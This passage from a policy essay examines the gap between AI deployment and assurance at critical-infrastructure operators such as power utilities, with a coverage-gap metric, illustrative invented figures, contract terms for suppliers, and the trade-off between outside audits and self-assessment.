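The federal inventories cover agencies' own systems, so a private utility's AI does not appear in them. Britain has no count of such systems either. RAND Europe's *AI monitoring and threat modelling in the UK’s critical national infrastructure*, a project with the government's AI Security Institute, starts from the premise that information is limited on where operators use AI, how much they depend on it and whether they have safeguards. RAND Europe is developing indicators of an operator's exposure to AI, the sources of its weak points and the maturity of its safeguards. The detailed work covers energy and water, with some analysis of food and telecommunications. The indicators could eventually produce a count, but so far the project has described the problem and not yet measured it.

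Researchers mostly agree that AI deployment is outpacing assurance. Thapa and colleagues conclude that infrastructure organisations are adopting generative AI and agents faster than assurance practices are maturing. Their review is qualitative, so it gives no rate for either.

Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) reach a similar view of the United States after a year of research, in the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper *Load-Bearing*. They draw lessons for AI in infrastructure from earlier technologies, mainly the internet. Utilities gradually connected their systems to it in the 1990s, then struggled for decades with the cyber threats that followed. They expect the same pattern with AI, with higher stakes. They also point out that AI depends on the infrastructure it helps to run, because data centres need power, water and telecommunications. For the example operator, a wrong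 disconnection could in principle cut off the data centre that hosts its own AI.

Evidence from industry is weaker. Lee (2026), the chief executive of Dragos, writes in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* that boards and investors are pushing AI into control systems and reducing the time for testing. Dragos sells security monitoring for those systems, and the article does not count the operators that cut their tests short. The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants, which can show what worries people in the field but not how many operators lack evidence.

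### Measuring the gap at one operator

An operator can measure its own gap without waiting for a national count:

gap = live decisions taken without current evidence ÷ all live decisions

A decision is covered only if the version of the AI now running has passed its tests for this use, the result has not expired, and conditions at the time of the decision were within the tested range. The mistaken disconnection of feeder 27 would count as uncovered because the network diagram was out of date.

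Suppose that the example operator accepted six updates a year, used each one at once and took three weeks to retest it. It would be uncovered for 6 × 3 = 18 of 52 weeks, or 35% of the time. But storms, and therefore decisions, are not spread evenly over the year. If a 16-week storm season brought 80% of the recommendations and three of the updates arrived during it, the uncovered share of decisions would be

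0.8 × 9/16 + 0.2 × 9/36 = 50%.

The table compares this with other schedules. All the numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that decisions are evenly spread within the storm season and within the rest of the year.

| Update policy | Uncovered share of the year | Uncovered share of decisions | Delay to each fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six updates used at once, three of them in the storm season | 35% | 50% | None |
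| Six updates used at once, all outside the storm season | 35% | 10% | None for updates that arrive outside the season; up to 16 weeks for the rest |
| One update a year, used at once in summer | 6% | 2% | Up to a year |
| Six updates, each held back until it passes | 0% | 0% | Three weeks |

Moving the updates out of the storm season cuts the uncovered decisions from 1,000 a year to 200 without making any test faster. Holding each update back closes this part of the gap, but if an update fixes a dangerous fault, the operator has to run the system with that fault for three more weeks.

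The measure is accurate only if the operator's list of AI systems is complete. Suppose the operator reports 200 uncovered decisions out of 2,000, or 10%, and then discovers that a device it bought years ago has been making 1,000 automated decisions a year with an untested AI. The true gap was 1,200 out of 3,000, or 40%. The operator should also report disconnections separately, because they can cause deaths, and a combined figure could look good even if they were poorly covered, as long as minor faults were covered well.

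### Why the gap opens

Buyers sometimes acquire AI without ordering it. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a review of 13 purchases at four agencies, describes maintenance-tracking software that came with an unrequested customer-service chatbot. Buying this way can bring improvements sooner, but a buyer who set no requirements for a feature has nothing to test it against and may not think of it as a new system.

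Other systems start as pilots. Brookings found that nearly 60% of federal uses with a known status were still in pilot or pre-deployment. When a pilot succeeds, its managers have usually measured whether it saves work, which doesn't show whether it is safe to rely on. The National Audit Office's *AI transcription tool used by probation officers highlights opportunities* describes a British tool that went from a pilot in 2025 to all probation officers by March 2026. The announcement gives an estimate of 450,000 hours saved a year and reports that staff found their notes better, but it gives no error rate for the notes. That may be acceptable for a transcript that an officer can correct the same day. But an operator that expanded a feeder-switching pilot on the same kind of evidence would not know how often it was wrong.

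Suppliers often hold the evidence that the buyer needs. Brookings found that contractors were involved in 72% of fully deployed federal AI uses whose origin is known. According to GAO, FEMA could not share the output of its damage-assessment AI with other federal and state partners because it had not obtained the necessary data rights when it signed the contract. An outside assessor who asked for the same output might face the same obstacle.

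Qualified people are scarce too. Officials at all five agencies that GAO interviewed said limited access to experts made it harder to buy AI. At Veterans Affairs, one team struggled to set criteria for choosing between bidders. Brookings counted only 160 federal listings for full-time jobs explicitly requiring AI expertise between the start of 2025 and its April 2026 report. A regional water company needs people who understand both AI and pumps, and it probably finds them even harder to hire.

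Even a well-staffed operator may lack a suitable method for assuring AI. Thapa and colleagues find that existing frameworks offer little guidance on old equipment, continuous operation or supplier-controlled models. Much of the research assumes that testers can inspect the model and test it offline, but a control room runs all year and may have only short windows for testing.

Emergencies can leave no time for assurance. FEMA bought AI to help communities write plans for reducing disaster damage, and its officials told GAO that a new contract would have taken too long. They used an existing contract, which limited the terms they could add, and so could not require the supplier to do further testing after the award. The disaster deadline was real and the decision may well have been right, but the agency gave up a safeguard for the life of the contract to save time at the start.

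The same pressure can last for years. *Managing the AI Future* (Aqrawi-Whitcomb, 2026) describes the Kurdistan Region of Iraq, which is digitising its payroll and public services and suffered 809 drone and missile attacks between February and April 2026. Most rules for AI depend on somebody being able to audit and correct a system after it goes live. That may be impossible if the network is down and the auditors are dealing with an attack.

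### Finding the systems and narrowing the riskiest

An operator with AI systems already in use should start by finding them. Purchase records and network traffic reveal some, and the operator can ask suppliers to declare any AI in the products they have sold. Staff know about others, including tools such as public chatbots used for troubleshooting without approval, a practice Thapa and colleagues call shadow AI. Staff won't report this if they expect punishment, so the operator could promise not to discipline anyone for anything they declare within a month.

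The next problem is deciding which functions to test first. Suppose the example operator finds 12 untested AI functions and has one assessor, who needs three weeks for each (invented figures). Testing them all would take 36 weeks. If only two of the functions can affect equipment, testing those first would cover the worst dangers by week 6. If the assessor worked in alphabetical order, one of those two might not be fully tested until week 36.

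While they wait, the operator should limit these two functions to advice, or suspend them if even advice is dangerous. If the operator no longer has enough people to manage without the AI, it should first narrow the AI's powers, then rebuild the fallback before the next storm season.

Older systems then need a deadline for passing their tests. The operator can give each one a temporary authority token that lapses unless the system passes. For example, the token might limit the system to giving advice and last 90 days. Deadlines tend to slip when missing them has no automatic consequence. Federal agencies had a year's notice of their deadline, but after it passed, the Environmental Protection Agency still had a deployed high-impact use that did not meet every requirement.

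### What to put in the contract

The supplier has most reason to agree to safeguards before the buyer signs. Aqrawi-Whitcomb argues that this leverage disappears once an AI is part of payroll, electricity dispatch or emergency response, and proposes four requirements for the contract:

- a data sheet on the system's data sources and known limitations;
- a decision log that auditors can use;
- an override and rollback procedure that names who can pause or reverse a decision;
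- a procedure for when data, connectivity or staffing falls below an acceptable level.

The example operator would need to add some terms of its own to the contract. Nextgov recommends a right to testing information, which would let the operator see what the supplier had tested and concentrate on the rest. Lee asks what happens if an AI product disappears overnight after a market crash. Dragos has a commercial interest, but the question is worth asking of any supplier. The contract could guarantee enough months of service for the operator to move to a replacement.

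The terms on updates need the most precise wording. The supplier should deliver a test copy of each new version at least three weeks before general release, keep the previous version available for at least three weeks afterwards, and force an update during the storm season only to fix an urgent security flaw. With the early copy, the operator can finish retesting by the release date, so its customers get the fix as soon as other operators' customers do.

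Large suppliers may refuse these terms. *Rewiring the state* (2026), from the British parliament's Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, warns that the public sector depends on a small number of technology companies, and a single distributor has even less bargaining power than a government. Several operators could ask for the same terms together. They could also share what they learn, which federal agencies have mostly failed to do. None of the four agencies whose purchases GAO reviewed was systematically collecting lessons from them, but all four have agreed to start.

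Aqrawi-Whitcomb warns that excessive requirements can exclude local firms and produce paperwork that only the largest suppliers can afford, and suggests keeping a requirement only if it helps the buyer understand, challenge, pause or safely degrade the system. A phone number that somebody answers during a storm would pass this test, but a 200-page ethics statement would not.

### Self-assessment or outside audit

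The operator's own engineers know the network, have access to the data and can retest the same week something changes. But they also work for the people who bought the AI. An engineer who finds a serious fault in October may have to tell a manager that the winter staffing plan, which depended on the AI working, is no longer possible.

An outside assessor is freer to report that fault, and one who has visited ten operators can recognise a problem that each of them thought was unique. But the operator usually chooses and pays the assessor, which weakens the assessor's independence, and an outsider may not know that the diagrams for one district are always late. Independent review also seems easy to postpone. NASA had not finished it, and it was the practice the Department of Energy waived.

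Sending every update to an outside assessor would not work. If each audit took three weeks after a six-week wait (invented figures), six evenly spaced updates a year would need 6 × 9 = 54 weeks of waiting and auditing. If each update were used immediately, the next would replace it before its audit was finished, so the version in use would never be fully audited. Holding each update back until its audit was finished would delay every fix by at least nine weeks.

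The example operator's own staff could run the routine retests. An outside assessor would examine the assurance case before the AI first gets authority to prepare disconnections, and again every summer. The assessor would also write some of the test cases and keep them secret, so that neither the supplier nor the operator could tune the system to pass them. For the visits to minor faults, self-assessment with occasional spot checks is probably enough. To protect the assessor's independence, the regulator could choose the firm and charge the operator for its work.

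### Faster adoption or waiting

People who want faster adoption point to the harm that happens without AI. Engineers already disconnect wrong feeders and miss fallen lines, and no regulator made them demonstrate a 1% error rate before they started. If engineers working alone picked the wrong feeder in four cases out of 100 and an AI-assisted team did so in one (invented rates), delaying adoption through a winter with 100 cases would lead to three more wrong disconnections, which no report on AI incidents would include. The Colorado child-protection trial gives a real example of such harm, since children whose risk scores stayed hidden had a higher rate of injuries.

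Attackers will also keep using AI while assurance work is under way. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a low-skilled attacker who used several commercial AI services to launch a widespread attack in February 2026. It also finds that defenders can use AI to search software for weaknesses and analyse network traffic quickly. The OT Cyber Coalition wants the government to support such defences in operational technology. If an operator takes two years to buy a defensive tool, the tool may not protect it against newer attacks.

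Those who would wait reply that an operator may be unable to undo early adoption. Pendleton and colleagues argue that once AI is built into infrastructure, problems will be difficult and prohibitively expensive to fix, and that fewer people will be left to intervene as AI replaces human labour. A utility that adopts a bad tool in 2027 might find in 2030 that it has lost the engineers who could work without it. Operators that share a model may also all make the same mistake in the same storm. Pendleton and colleagues want the safeguards built now, while investment is under way and the systems are still easy to change, but they do not ask operators to give up AI.

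I find neither argument convincing for AI in general.

 

The strength of each depends on how easily staff can reverse the decision, how well they would manage without the AI, and how soon they would notice that it had gone wrong. An operator can put numbers on part of this. Take one update to the example operator's software, with invented rates. The present version is wrong in 2% of cases. A good update would lower this to 1%, and a harmful one would raise it to 10%. Compared with three weeks of testing first, immediate installation gains 1 percentage point if the update is good and loses 8 if it is harmful. If *q* is the probability that an update is harmful, installing at once is better on average only if

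(1 − *q*) × 1 > *q* × 8, which means *q* < 1/9, or about 11%.

If staff could spot a harmful update and restore the old version after one week instead of three, the loss would shrink to about 2.7 points, and the operator could tolerate a *q* of up to 27%. Detection within a week may be realistic for visits to minor faults, which produce dozens of outcomes a week. But disconnections average only about six every three weeks, too few for anyone to notice the change.

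The operator can therefore settle the question for disconnections by using its own retests to record how often the supplier's updates are harmful. To be 95% confident that *q* is below one in nine, it would need 26 consecutive updates with no harmful ones, which would take more than four years at six updates a year. Until then, it should hold back updates to the disconnection function, but it can reasonably install updates for minor faults immediately if rollback works.

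Before adopting an AI for the first time, an operator needs to know how often its engineers are wrong without it, which probably few operators have measured. The operator can measure both error rates on the same storms by running the AI for a winter without showing engineers its output. If the AI does clearly better, the operator can tell its regulator how many extra errors to expect from each further month of delay. If it does worse, the operator has lost only what it spent on testing.

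An urgent security flaw is different, because attackers may exploit it within the three weeks. The operator should install the fix immediately, restrict the AI to advice until the retest is complete, and put an extra engineer on shift.
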